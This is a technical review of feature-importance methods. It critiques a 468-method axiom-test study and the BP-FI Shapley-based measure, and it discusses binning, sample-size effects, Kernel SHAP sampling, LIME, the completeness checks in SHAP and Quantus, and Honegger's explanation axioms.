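To fix this, they average the SHAP scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which they report reduces reversals to below 1%. Symmetric features then get approximately equal scores. The average describes the training procedure and the data rather than any model a lender uses, so it is more useful to a scientist studying the data than to an applicant contesting a decision.

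Averaging over seeds evens out only the choices that the seeds randomise. If the software always picks the first of two identical columns, the first copy gets the higher score in all 25 models, and the analyst has to shuffle the column order before each training run to get equal average scores.

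## Range and bounds: do the scores stay within known limits?

Symmetry does not limit the size of scores, so two clones that each score 40 pass Test 3. Tests 4 to 7 check the size.

| Test | Every score must be | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (range) | at least 0 | 438 | 29 |
| 5 (range) | at most 1 | 200 | 267 |
| 6 (bounds) | at least $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)/n$ | 97 | 370 |
| 7 (bounds) | at most $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)$ | 132 | 335 |

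One method gave no result on any table. Pries and colleagues publish these totals but don't name the methods that failed, so readers have to infer the causes from how the methods compute their scores.

### Scores below zero

Most methods cannot produce a negative score, because they count something, take absolute values or add up reductions in impurity. Even among the 29 failures, at least eight involve undefined scores, which automatically fail Tests 4 and 5. These eight are the five methods that fail Test 2 only because one sum is undefined and the three that pass it only because both sums are undefined.

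A correlation coefficient is negative when the target falls as the feature rises. In the table of three bits, the correlation of $X_1$ with the target is 0.218. Swapping the 0s and 1s in that column changes the correlation to −0.218 but doesn't change the information the column contains. A filter that reports signed correlations therefore violates the range axiom. But none of the 28 tables has a feature that is negatively correlated with its target, so such a filter can still pass Test 4, and one based on Spearman's rank correlation does. Adding one recoded column to the tables would make the test much better at detecting these filters.

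Permutation scores can be negative by chance, because a shuffled column sometimes fits the targets better than the original. Suppose a model predicts the coin-flip target of the null-independent table from one of the useless features and gets exactly half of its 2,000 predictions right. After a shuffle, the share of correct predictions typically moves by about 0.011 in either direction, so the score falls below −0.01 in roughly one shuffle out of six. An average over ten shuffles would fall below −0.01 less than once in 400 attempts.

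The study contains 57 methods of this kind, formed by pairing each of 19 models with permutation importance and two variants that choose replacement values more carefully. At least 33 of them must pass Test 4, because only 29 methods in the whole study fail it and five of those are methods with undefined scores. The fixed draw probably helps, since a model trained on a balanced table is unlikely to use a useless column, and shuffling a column the model doesn't use changes nothing. A slightly negative permutation score does little harm if the analyst reads it as zero.

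### Scores above one

Many methods use a scale unrelated to 1. The default importance score in XGBoost's *Python API Reference* is the number of times the trees split on a feature, so a feature with two splits fails Test 5. ELI5, a library for inspecting models, instead reports the average gain per split by default. The R package caret normally scales its scores so that the highest is 100. Pries and colleagues evidently switched this off for at least one method, because the highest score they print for caret's random forest is 37.7.

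Permutation scores can exceed 1 even when the performance measure cannot. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, demonstrate their software on artificial data where the target is $2x_1+x_3$ plus a little noise. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error of a random forest by 6.67. For an XGBoost model, shuffling $x_1$ lowers $R^2$ from nearly 1 to about −0.6, which gives $x_1$ a score of 1.62. $R^2$ is never above 1, but it has no lower limit and is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

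Test 7 is stricter than Test 5 only on the three tables where the total dependency is 0. The difference between the two failure counts therefore shows that at least 68 methods keep their scores at or below 1 on every table but score useless columns above 0. For example, lssvmRadial gives each useless column 0.5, which is within the range but above the upper bound of 0.

For many other methods, the only problem is probably scale. At least 150 fail Test 7 but pass Test 8, which requires null-independent features to score 0. These methods score useless columns correctly, but fail Test 7 because they give informative columns scores above 1.

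### Informative columns that score too little

Few of the 370 methods that fail Test 6 do so because of negative scores, since at least 341 of them do not fail Test 4. Redundant features are probably a more common cause. For example, in the binary table with a clone of $X_1$, a removal rule gives both copies a score of 0, below their lower bound of 0.143.

A partial substitute has a similar but weaker effect. In Burk and colleagues' data, $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no influence of its own on the target. With a random forest, the permutation score of $x_1$ is 3.7 times that of $x_3$. The leave-one-covariate-out score of $x_1$ is only 1.5 times that of $x_3$, because a model retrained without $x_1$ can use $x_2$ instead.

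Methods can also give scores below the lower bound without any redundancy. On the original three bits, the lower bound is $(4/7)/3\approx0.190$ for each bit. A single decision tree that uses Gini impurity gives the bit it splits on first 1/7, or 0.143, of the credit. The Shapley value of a linear model's $R^2$ gives $X_1$ 0.048.

Scale matters here too, but larger scores make Test 6 easier to pass and Tests 5 and 7 harder. BP-FI scores divided by ten would fail Test 6 and pass the other three tests, while BP-FI scores in percentages would pass Test 6 and fail Tests 5 and 7. A method with large scores can therefore pass Test 6 even if it gives an informative column far too small a share.

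A score below the lower bound is right for some purposes. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and wants to know which are associated with a disease and which are necessary for the best possible prediction. A biomarker that duplicates another is associated with the disease but unnecessary for prediction. They point out that the doctor can't answer both questions with a single score. Leave-one-covariate-out importance is suited to the second question, so it should give the duplicate a score of 0 and fail Test 6.

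Pries and colleagues say the bounds are useful for later proofs, but they don't argue that a good score must respect them. The lower bound also becomes weaker as the number of features grows, because it is divided by that number. With 100 features it is at most 0.01, which is no more than the tolerance. I would therefore give the 370 failures less weight than the count suggests.

### What rescaling changes

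Dividing scores by their sum can change whether a method passes three of the four tests. Suppose the target is a coin flip and a table has two identical columns, each equal to the target. Both have a dependency of 1, so the lower bound for each is ½. A boosted ensemble splits 90 times on one copy and 10 times on the other. The next table shows the results for these split counts, for the random forest scores that Pries and colleagues report for the binary table with a clone and $Y^2$, and for a forest trained on three useless columns.

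| Scores | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 | Test 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies: 90, 10 | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| After division: 0.9, 0.1 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Binary table: 12.1, 11.7, 17.9, 15.2, 37.7 | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| After division: 0.128, 0.124, 0.189, 0.161, 0.399 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Pure noise: 0.0007, 0.0006, 0.0005 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
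| After division: 0.39, 0.33, 0.28 | passes | passes | passes | fails |

In the first case, the division corrects the scale, which makes it clear that one copy gets too little credit. In the second case, it corrects all the violations, because the credit is spread fairly evenly in the forest. All the divided scores are above their lower bounds, which are 0.114 for each bit and 0.2 for $Y^2$.

On pure noise, the division causes a failure, just as it does for the forests that nearly pass Test 1. In an illustrative case with 2,000 rows, a forest's impurity reductions would add up to roughly 0.002, which is within the tolerance.

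Dividing scores by their sum is safest when the scores are never negative. CatBoost, another boosting library, can scale its default scores to add up to 100 because they are never negative, according to the *Feature Importance* page of its documentation. CatBoost also offers a score based on the change in loss, which can be negative.

Min-max rescaling, another common method, subtracts the lowest score from every score and then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) applies it to absolute scores from four methods to compare them. The highest score is then always 1 and the lowest always 0, so the scores are guaranteed to pass Tests 4 and 5. But on the binary table, it gives $X_1$ a score of 0 and its clone 0.015, both below the lower bound. On pure noise,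 it gives one useless column a score of 1. If all the scores are equal, as they should be for the three original bits, it divides zero by zero.

Another approach scales scores to a reference point rather than an upper limit. *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) includes a column of random noise and divides every permutation score by that column's score, so a result of 1 means no better than noise. These ratios are easy to interpret, but the divisor is unreliable. On rows the model has not seen, a noise column's permutation score is close to zero and may be negative, which would reverse the sign of every other score.

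### Does the scale matter?

Pries and colleagues argue that a score of 4.2 can't be interpreted without known limits. This is a good argument for having limits, but not for choosing 0 and 1 in particular. On CatBoost's default scale, 4.2 means 4.2% of the total. A score without an upper limit can also be interpreted if it has units. In Burk and colleagues' example, the target's variance is about 5, so a rise of 6.67 in squared error means that, after shuffling, the model does worse than guessing the average.

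Known limits also don't guarantee that a score is easy to interpret. Mask learning, one of Levi-Yosefi and colleagues' four methods, finds a small set of columns that is enough to preserve a model's predictions, and gives each column a score from 0 to 1. When the model predicted the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers, the column of past finishing positions scored the maximum of 1. It tied with at least three other columns and appeared fourth because the tied columns were listed alphabetically. The other three methods ranked it first. A reader who saw only its score of 1 might have thought it was the single most important column.

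Many analysts only need the order of the features, which doesn't depend on a common scale. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), for example, ranks features separately for three models, takes each feature's median rank, and uses the rescaled scores only to break ties. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues also compare rankings, not score sizes. They count scores as tied if they differ by no more than 1% of the gap between a method's highest and lowest scores. Unlike the fixed tolerance of 0.01, this rule works equally well on any scale.

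They found that in regression tasks, replacing one column at a time with a constant ranked the columns in much the same order as Shapley methods did. It was also faster than Kernel SHAP, an approximate Shapley method, by a median factor of 9.3. An analyst who only wants the top ten columns in a regression task could reasonably use the faster method, whatever its scores add up to. The methods agreed much less in classification tasks, the only kind that Pries and colleagues test.

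An analyst who wants to say how much more one feature matters than another needs more than the ranking, and rescaling the scores doesn't solve this problem. Burk and colleagues compared rescaled permutation scores from several packages. One package gave the same ranking as the others but different relative scores, probably because it uses root mean squared error. For a perfect model of their data, shuffling raises the mean squared error by 8 for $x_1$ and by 2 for $x_3$, so their shares are 80% and 20%. With root mean squared error, the shares are about 68% and 32%. Both pairs add up to 1 and stay within the range.

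An analyst deciding which columns to drop needs a score of zero to reliably mean that a column is unimportant, but doesn't need scores to have an upper limit. An example in scikit-learn's user guide keeps only features whose average permutation score is more than two standard deviations above zero.

Other selection rules depend on the total. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) sets its cut-off 20% above the score each feature would have if all were equally important. For $n$ features whose scores add up to 1, the cut-off is $1.2/n$. On the binary table with a clone, it would be 0.30. The highest BP-FI score there is 0.298, so the rule would discard all four columns, although together they determine the target.

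The upper bound matters most when an analyst compares tables. When scores are divided by their sum, each column scores about 1/3 in a table of three useless columns, and also in a table of three bits that together determine the target. To choose between these tables, the analyst needs either scores that respect the upper bound or a separate measure of how well all the columns together predict the target.

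## Which methods pass most tests, and what is the ranking worth?

BP-FI passes all 18 tests, and no other method passes more than 11. Pries and colleagues report that 424 of the 468 methods fail more than half of the tests. They appear to include every method with eight or fewer passes, and so to count missing results as failures. The most common number of passes is five.

Five methods share second place with 11 passes, and another 14 pass ten tests. Eleven of the top 20 come from two feature-selection packages, FSinR in R and ITMO_FS in Python. Six of FSinR's 11 methods are in the top 20. SHAP, SAGE and permutation methods make up nearly half of the collection, but none is in the top 20.

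The five methods in second place are all filters that score each feature alone, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Gain ratio is the mutual information between feature and target, divided by the feature's own entropy.
- Symmetrical uncertainty is twice the mutual information, divided by the sum of the two entropies. It takes two of the five places because both packages include it.
- Cramér's V is a rescaled chi-squared statistic.
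- Rough-set consistency is the share of rows in which the feature's value settles the target.

From these textbook definitions, one can work out their scores on the binary table with a clone and $Y^2$, and on the XOR table.

| Method | Tests passed | $X_2$, one of the bits | $Y^2$ | One XOR coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP-FI | 18 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Gain ratio | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cramér's V | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
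| Symmetrical uncertainty | 11 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rough-set consistency | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three of these methods pass the same number of tests, but two of them assign a single bit as much importance as a column that determines the target, while the third assigns the bit no importance.

### Useless, perfect and added features

Test 8 requires null-independent features to score 0, and 184 methods fail it. Test 9 requires that only null-independent features score 0, and 370 fail it. Any filter that scores features one at a time fails Test 9, because it gives 0 to two coin flips when the target is their XOR. A removal rule also fails, because it gives 0 to both copies of a duplicated column. For an analyst who drops low-scoring columns, failing Test 9 is more serious than failing only Test 8, because it can lead the analyst to discard information rather than just keep some uninformative columns.

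In Test 11, 326 methods score some feature higher than a fully informative one. Pries and colleagues ask what it could mean for a feature to be more important than one that gives perfect information. Some of these failures may be milder than that, because the higher-scoring feature is also fully informative. In the binary tables, for example, the correlation with the target is 0.96 for $Y^2$ and 0.91 for $Y^3$, both fully informative, so a correlation filter fails Test 11 even if it ranks both above all the bits.

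Tests 13 and 14 check whether adding a feature can raise or lower the score of another. 216 methods fail test 13 and 145 fail test 14, including all filters that score each feature alone, because their scores don't depend on the other features. Test 12, on coarser bins, has 98 failures and 129 missing results, mostly because of the time limit. Test 15 is one of the easiest, as only 58 methods fail it by raising a feature's score when a clone is added.

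### Tests with exact target values

Three tests require specific scores. In Test 10, one feature equals the target and the other two are useless, so the scores should be 1, 0 and 0. Only 31 methods pass. Most of the others, 360 methods, give the informative feature a score other than 1. Fewer than 100 methods give either useless feature a score other than 0, so the usual problem is the scale of the scores.

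Test 17 requires a score of ½ for each XOR coin flip, both with and without an unrelated third feature, and 13 methods pass. Permutation importance can give each flip about ½. Shuffling a flip changes its value in about half of the rows, so a model that has learned the pattern perfectly loses about half of its accuracy. The match with BP-FI is a coincidence, because permutation importance also gives about ½ to each of the three bits in the binary table, where BP-FI gives ⅓.

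Chance also affects whether such a method passes. With 1,000 rows, the average of five shuffles typically differs from ½ by 0.007, so a score is within the tolerance of 0.01 about five times out of six. Test 17 requires four such scores to be within the tolerance, so a permutation method would fail it about half the time even with a perfect model.

Only five methods pass Test 18, which requires scores of $p$ and $1-p$ on the 11 probability tables. They are BP-FI, a random forest and three filters (mutual information, rough-set consistency and the Fechner correlation). All five also pass Test 10, but the three filters give both coin flips a score of 0 on the XOR tables.

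The filters succeed on the probability tables because the two features have no shared contribution to divide. The first feature reveals the target in a share $p$ of the rows and the second in the rest, so the dependency each one adds is unaffected by whether the other is already known. A method can therefore score both correctly by considering each feature separately.

The three filters compute $p$ in different ways. The target is a fair coin flip with one bit of entropy, so a feature that reveals it in a share $p$ of the rows has $p$ bits of mutual information with it. Rough-set consistency measures that share directly. The Fechner correlation counts how often the feature and the target are on the same side of their averages, subtracts how often they are on opposite sides, and divides by the number of rows. They are on the same side in all the rows where the target is revealed and in half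 of the others, which again gives $p$. In the XOR table, each flip alone carries no information about the target, so all three filters return 0.

The random forest is the only method besides BP-FI that passes all three exact-value tests. It is also one of the three forests that nearly pass Test 1. Yet with ten passes in total, it ranks below gain ratio.

Pries and colleagues are not surprised that so many methods miss the exact values, because earlier researchers had rarely specified them. Most earlier work with artificial data only checked whether a method could separate useless features from useful ones. One of the few exceptions Pries and colleagues found is an example by Owen and Prieur, in which two features determine each other and should therefore each get ½.

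### Two scores that ignore the data

One way to judge the ranking is to see how well a method can do without looking at the data. Suppose one function gives every feature a score of 0, and another gives each of $N$ features a score of $1/N$. We can work out how both would do from the test definitions alone.

| Test | Requirement | Methods that pass | All zeros | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
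| 1 | Correct total | 1 | fails | fails |
| 2 | Stable total | 92 | passes | passes |
| 3 | Symmetry | 45 | passes | passes |
| 4 | No score below 0 | 438 | passes | passes |
| 5 | No score above 1 | 200 | passes | passes |
| 6 | Lower bound | 97 | fails | passes |
| 7 | Upper bound | 132 | passes | fails |
| 8 | Null-independent features score 0 | 283 | passes | fails |
| 9 | Only null-independent features score 0 | 97 | fails | passes |
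| 10 | Scores of 1, 0 and 0 | 31 | fails | fails |
| 11 | No score above a fully informative feature's | 141 | passes | passes |
| 12 | Fewer bins never score higher | 241 | passes | passes |
| 13 | An added feature can raise a score | 243 | fails | fails |
| 14 | An added feature can lower a score | 314 | fails | passes |
| 15 | A clone does not raise the original's score | 365 | passes | passes |
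| 16 | Column order does not matter | 172 | passes | passes |
| 17 | Correct scores on XOR | 13 | fails | fails |
| 18 | Correct scores on the probability tables | 5 | fails | fails |
| | **Total passed** | | **10** | **11** |

The function that returns only zeros passes ten tests, and about 450 of the 468 methods pass fewer. It passes the five axiom tests mentioned earlier. It also passes Test 8 because zero is the correct score for useless features, Tests 11 and 12 because all its scores are tied, and Tests 15 and 16 because its scores never change.

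Equal shares pass 11 tests, which ties them for second place. The shares always add up to 1, which passes Test 2 but fails Test 1 on the three tables where the total should be 0. On those tables the shares also break the upper bound and fail Test 8. They always meet the lower bound, $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)/N$, because no dependency exceeds 1 and each share is $1/N$. They pass Test 9 because they are never 0. Adding a column lowers every share, which passes Test 14 but fails Test 13. On XOR, each flip gets the correct ½ when the table has only the two flips, but each feature gets ⅓ when the table also has an unrelated third.

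A small change would put equal shares alone in second place. If the function returned 0 for any single-column table, it would also pass Test 13, because the lone coin flip's score would rise from 0 to ½ when the other flip is added. The function would then pass 12 tests, although its scores would still depend only on the number of columns.

A method that ignores the data is already in the top 20. It is listed as "null", after a baseline model in the R package caret, and has ten passes and eight failures. According to R Documentation's *Fit a simple, non-informative model*, this model predicts the most common class for every row, and its fit does not use the features' values. The collection scores it with another R package, vip, by how much the model's predictions change with each feature. They never change, so every feature should get 0, and the ten passes match the result for all zeros.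 The collection also includes the null model with scores from caret's own routine, but that version is not in the top 20, probably because caret scores the features directly from the data when a model has no importance measure of its own.

The next table compares the 19 methods ranked behind BP-FI with the whole collection, excluding BP-FI. It shows the share of possible passes each group achieves, counting missing results as no pass.

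| Tests | The 19 methods behind BP-FI | All 467 other methods |
|---|---|---|
| The ten that all zeros pass | 86% | 45% |
| Tests 13 and 14 | 21% | 59% |
| Tests 1, 6, 9, 10, 17 and 18 | 20% | 8% |

The leading methods rank highest mostly because they pass more of the tests that a function returning only zeros would pass. They also do better than average on Tests 1, 6, 9, 10, 17 and 18, but still fail those tests four times out of five. They are worse than average at responding to other features, which is unsurprising because so many of them are filters. A high rank is therefore a poor reason to choose a method. The individual test results are more useful, especially Test 9 for selecting columns and Test 17 for someone who suspects that features matter in combination.

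### Requirements taken from one method's theorems

All 18 requirements follow from what Pries and colleagues had already proved about BP-FI or worked out for it on a particular table. BP-FI's perfect result was therefore certain before they ran the experiment, and they describe it as expected. The same four researchers had introduced the dependency measure similarly in the paper by Berkelmans and colleagues, which listed requirements that only their measure met in full.

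Pries and colleagues give a reason for almost every property they require, such as that a clone makes the original's information less valuable. Many of these reasons are convincing regardless of who gives them, but the selection of tests still favours BP-FI. Of the paper's 16 numbered properties, the only two without a test describe things that BP-FI does not guarantee. One relates to individual rationality, the condition that a feature should score at least its own dependency. If that condition had been a nineteenth test, BP-FI would have failed it, and the filter that scores each feature by $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)$ would have passed.

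That filter also helps show where BP-FI's 18 passes come from. It uses the same dependency measure without the Shapley formula, and by the test definitions it would pass 12 tests (all except 1, 2, 9, 13, 14 and 17), one more than any of BP-FI's rivals in the study.

The reverse experiment keeps the Shapley formula and replaces Dep with the uncertainty coefficient, which is the mutual information divided by the target's entropy. This method would pass 17 tests. It would give the correct totals, XOR scores and scores on the probability tables, and would fail only Test 6, where the lower bound is defined by Dep. In the smallest table with binned features, the feature with ten bins has a dependency of 0.89, so its lower bound is 0.30, but its score under the uncertainty coefficient would be about 0.11.

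The wide gap between BP-FI and its rivals is therefore good evidence for the Shapley formula combined with a suitable measure of information, but hardly evidence for Dep in particular. This is because changing the measure makes the method fail only one more test, and that test assumes Dep.

Another objection is that the ranking gives all tests equal weight. Pries and colleagues accept that the tests differ in difficulty, since never giving a negative score is much easier than finding the exact values on 11 tables. They note that the Fechner correlation passes Test 18 but misses the top 20. They also describe their aim as finding out which methods have the properties, "not necessarily finding the best and most fair ranking".

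Equal weights also count some faults several times. The random forest that passes all the exact-value tests divides its scores by their sum, so they add up to 1 even when every column is useless. This division causes it to fail Tests 1, 7 and 8. If the software skipped the division on tables where the forest detects no useful columns, the method could pass 13 tests and rank second alone.

Pries and colleagues defend their use of default settings by saying that nobody knows the best settings in advance and that searching for them was outside the study's scope. This is reasonable for a survey of software as people usually run it, but a method may have failed a test because of its default settings rather than the idea behind it. Each method also ran only once, so a difference of one or two passed tests between methods that involve chance means little.

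### BP-FI with too few rows

Real tables lack the exact proportions of the 28 test tables, so BP-FI can count sampling noise as information. In Pries and colleagues' example, five useless features and the target each take one of ten values.

The problem starts well before all five features are known. For a table of 1,000 rows, the expected measured dependency is roughly as follows.

| Useless features known | Measured dependency | True dependency |
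|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 |

With two features there are 100 combinations and about ten rows for each, which is too few to show that the target is evenly spread. With three, a typical combination occurs only once or twice. BP-FI would give each of the five features about 0.2, the same score it would give five columns that each determine the target. Reducing the measured dependency of all five to 0.13 would take about ten million rows. A permutation score on rows held out from training avoids this problem, because a model that has memorised noise predicts new rows no better than chance.

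The bicycle table has only 731 rows, and one of its features is the number of days since data collection began. That number is different in every row, so it determines the rentals exactly within the table. Unless an analyst bins it, BP-FI treats it as fully informative, and no other feature can score higher. The same would be true of a customer number in a bank's records.

### Binning

Grouping values into bins reduces this effect, but the scores then depend on the choice of bins. Suppose a useless column contains 1,000 different measurements and the target is a fair coin flip. The measured dependency is about 0.08 with ten equal bins, about 0.25 with 100 bins, and 1 without binning.

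Too few bins can hide a real relationship. Suppose people rent bicycles only on days when the temperature is between its 25th and 75th percentiles. Four bins with equal numbers of days give a dependency of 1, but two bins split at the median give a dependency of 0, because each contains as many days with rentals as without.

Pries and colleagues recommend research into which binning methods work best. They don't see it as a fault that features with more possible values tend to score higher, since such features can hold more information. This is right if the table shows the true probabilities, but in a small sample much of the apparent extra information is noise.

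### A useful feature that scores zero

Adding rows does not solve every problem. Pries and colleagues describe a table with two coin-flip features and a target that is 0 or 1 with equal probability overall.

| $X_2$ | $X_1$ | Probability that $Y=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

If we know only that $X_2=1$, the probability that $Y=0$ is 3/4. Learning $X_1$ as well moves it to 5/8 or 7/8. But the dependency is ½ both on $X_2$ alone and on the two features together, because Dep averages the distance from the original probability of ½. One value of $X_1$ reduces this distance by 1/8 and the other increases it by 1/8, so the average stays the same.

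$X_1$ still gets a small score because it has a dependency of 1/8 by itself:

$$\mathrm{FI}(X_1)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac1{16},\qquad \mathrm{FI}(X_2)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac18\right)=\tfrac7{16}.$$

Pries and colleagues call the result counterintuitive, because knowing $X_1$ allows much better predictions in some rows. But $X_1$ improves only the predicted probabilities. It never changes the best guess for the target, which is right 75% of the time with or without $X_1$. For a target split evenly between 0 and 1, Dep is always twice the accuracy of the best guess, minus 1, so a feature that changes the probabilities but not the best guess adds nothing to Dep.

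A slight change to the example lowers the score to exactly zero. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and the clinic uses two kinds of test kit at random. The better kit gives the right result 7/8 of the time and the other 5/8. Knowing only which kit was used does not help predict whether a patient is ill, and adding the kit type to the test result leaves the dependency at ½. The kit type is therefore null-independent, and BP-FI gives it 0. Pries and colleagues say that a feature with a score of 0 can be removed from the dataset, but a doctor would want to know whether a positive result means a 62.5% or an 87.5% chance of disease. With the uncertainty coefficient as the worth, the kit type would score about 0.03.

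They are unsure how much this affects BP-FI in general and suggest looking for a different distance or a measure that also tests for conditional dependence. A different distance would also change BP-FI's scores on other tables, including the one-third bounds and shares that depend on the value Dep assigns to partial information.

### Computing time and use since 2023

BP-FI computes Dep for every subset of features, so each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. The bicycle table's 12 features have 4,096 subsets, which is easy because computing Dep requires only counting rows, not training a model. For much larger tables, Pries and colleagues call for approximations. One standard approach is to average over a random sample of the orders in which features can be added. This would save time but would not solve the problem of having too few rows, because every order still ends with the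 full set of features.

The full calculation also produces the dependency on every subset of columns, so an analyst who can keep only three can look up which three have the highest dependency together. Pries and colleagues recommend this over picking the three highest-scoring columns, which may duplicate one another.

They also suggest using BP-FI to study a model by replacing the target with the model's predictions. This shows which features carry information about the predictions, but not which ones the model uses. For example, if a model outputs $X_1$ and the table contains a clone of $X_1$, BP-FI gives each copy an importance of ½.

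The authors' Python package for BP-FI, *bp_feature_importance*, is on PyPI at version 0.0.2. *Fundamentals of Data Science* reprints the numbers from the 468-method comparison. A short search of the web, preprints and the medical literature found no independent rerun of the comparison since 2023, and no study that applies BP-FI to a real dataset.

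## What do axiom tests show for explanations of single predictions?

The tests so far judged one set of scores for a whole table. Local efficiency, which SHAP satisfied in the earlier bicycle example, applies to each prediction separately. The scores must add up to the model's output minus a baseline:

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=f(x)-b,$$

where $x$ is the row, $f(x)$ the model's output for it, and $b$ either the average output or the output for a reference row. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a house that a model values at 600,000 when the average is 500,000. Its size adds 40,000, its location adds 80,000 and its condition subtracts 20,000, which accounts for the difference of 100,000.

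Exact Shapley values satisfy local efficiency for the same reason that BP-FI's scores add up to the total dependency, which is that Shapley values always sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Here the worth $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ keep their values from the row, so the sum is the output minus the baseline, however the absent features are filled in.

### What sampling does to Kernel SHAP

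Exact Shapley values require the worth of every feature set. Kernel SHAP turns the calculation into a regression that can use a sample of the sets. It chooses the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{S}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

over all sets except the empty and the full one, with the condition that the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. If the regression includes every set, its solution is the exact Shapley value.

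A model of a smoke alarm outputs 1 if the power is on and at least one of two sensors detects smoke. The reference row has everything off, and the row to explain has everything on. The exact Shapley values are 2/3 for the power and 1/6 for each sensor. The regression might use only three of the six possible sets: the power alone (worth 0), the second sensor alone (worth 0), and the power with the first sensor (worth 1). The scores that fit these worths perfectly are 0 for the power, 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second.

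These scores still add up to 1, because the regression imposes that condition whatever the sample. But the two sensors are interchangeable and have different scores, so symmetry fails. Sampling can likewise give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey describe Kernel SHAP and exact Shapley values as equal in expectation, which is a statement about averages over many samples and guarantees nothing about a single run. (With three features, software would simply use all six sets. With 30 it cannot.)

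### Why LIME's scores need not add up

LIME explains a row by fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs for artificial rows near it. The linear model's prediction for the row itself can differ from the original model's output. Suppose the original model outputs $x^2$ and the row has $x=3$. If the artificial values are spread around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting line is $6x-8$, which gives 10 at $x=3$, while the original model outputs 9.

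The coefficient, 6, also measures something different from a Shapley value. It measures how steeply the output rises near the row, not the total rise of 9 as the feature goes from a reference value of 0 to its actual value of 3. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, point out that one must multiply LIME's coefficients by the feature values before comparing them with contributions. That gives $6\times3=18$, which can be interpreted only together with the intercept of −8. A test of local efficiency on LIME's raw coefficients therefore mostly confirms that LIME was designed to estimate local slopes rather than contributions.

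### The checks built into software

The SHAP library checks local efficiency automatically when it explains tree ensembles. It adds a row's scores to the average output and compares the result with the model's output for that row. The program stops with an error if the difference for any row exceeds a tolerance, which in recent versions is 0.01 plus 1% of the output. The check covers only scores for the model's raw output, such as log-odds, and users can switch it off.

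A common cause of failure is a table whose columns do not match the training data. Rounding can also cause failure, because a value very close to a tree's threshold may fall on one side in the model and on the other in the explainer. The library's similar check for neural networks can fail when the network contains an operation that the explainer does not support. The check detects these calculation faults well, but the alarm scores of 0, 1 and 0 would pass, and so would an explanation that divided the house's extra 100,000 equally among its three features.

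Quantus, an open-source library for evaluating explanations, has a completeness metric that works on scores from any method. It compares the sum of the scores with the difference between the model's output for the row and its output when a baseline replaces the whole row. As originally released, the metric returns "true" only if the two numbers are exactly equal, so a rounding error in the last decimal place is enough to make the test fail.

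The metric's default settings cause two larger problems. Quantus first divides the scores by the largest one, which turns 40,000, 80,000 and −20,000 into 0.5, 1 and −0.25. These add up to 1.25, which can't match a difference in price. The default baseline is "black", which comes from image data and has no natural meaning for a table. Even with the division switched off, SHAP scores measured from the average prediction will usually fail if the metric uses a single baseline row, because the two baselines imply different totals. An analyst has to match the baseline and the scale before treating a failure as evidence about the explanation.

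### Honegger's three axioms

Honegger's master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested three other requirements:

- Identity: identical rows must have identical explanations.
- Separability: different rows must have different explanations.
- Stability: similar rows must have similar explanations.

Efficiency, symmetry, range and bounds each compare the scores in one explanation with the worth of some feature set, while Honegger's axioms compare whole explanations with one another and use no worth function. Neither group implies the other. For example, dividing every prediction's surplus equally among the features satisfies local efficiency and Honegger's identity axiom, but it violates Honegger's separability axiom whenever two different houses have the same predicted price.

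The first dataset contained sale prices for about 21,000 homes around Seattle, with 16 features. The second had a year of hourly records from 100 machines, with 19 features and five outcomes (no failure, or the failure of one of four components). Honegger trained boosted trees on both datasets and a neural network on the second, then used LIME and SHAP to explain predictions for rows of the test data.

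| Data and model | Axiom | Checks | LIME violations | SHAP violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, trees | Identity | 5,355 | 5,355 | 0 |
| | Separability | 28,670,670 | 134 | 28 |
| | Stability | 5,355 | 4 | 0 |
| Machine failures, trees | Identity | 218,115 | 218,115 | 0 |
| | Separability | 218,115 | 22,163 | 312 |
| | Stability | 218,115 | 164 | 316 |
| Machine failures, network | Identity | 5,456 | 5,456 | 0 |
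| | Separability | 5,456 | 0 | 0 |
| | Stability | 5,456 | 26 | 2 |

LIME violated the identity axiom for every explanation, while SHAP never did. LIME draws its artificial rows at random, so its scores change from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed, and Honegger counts the need for a seed as a failure. All 228,926 violations therefore come from this one property of LIME. Kernel SHAP, which Honegger used for the neural network, can also involve sampling, so it repeats its scores exactly only if it considers every feature set or draws the same sample each time.

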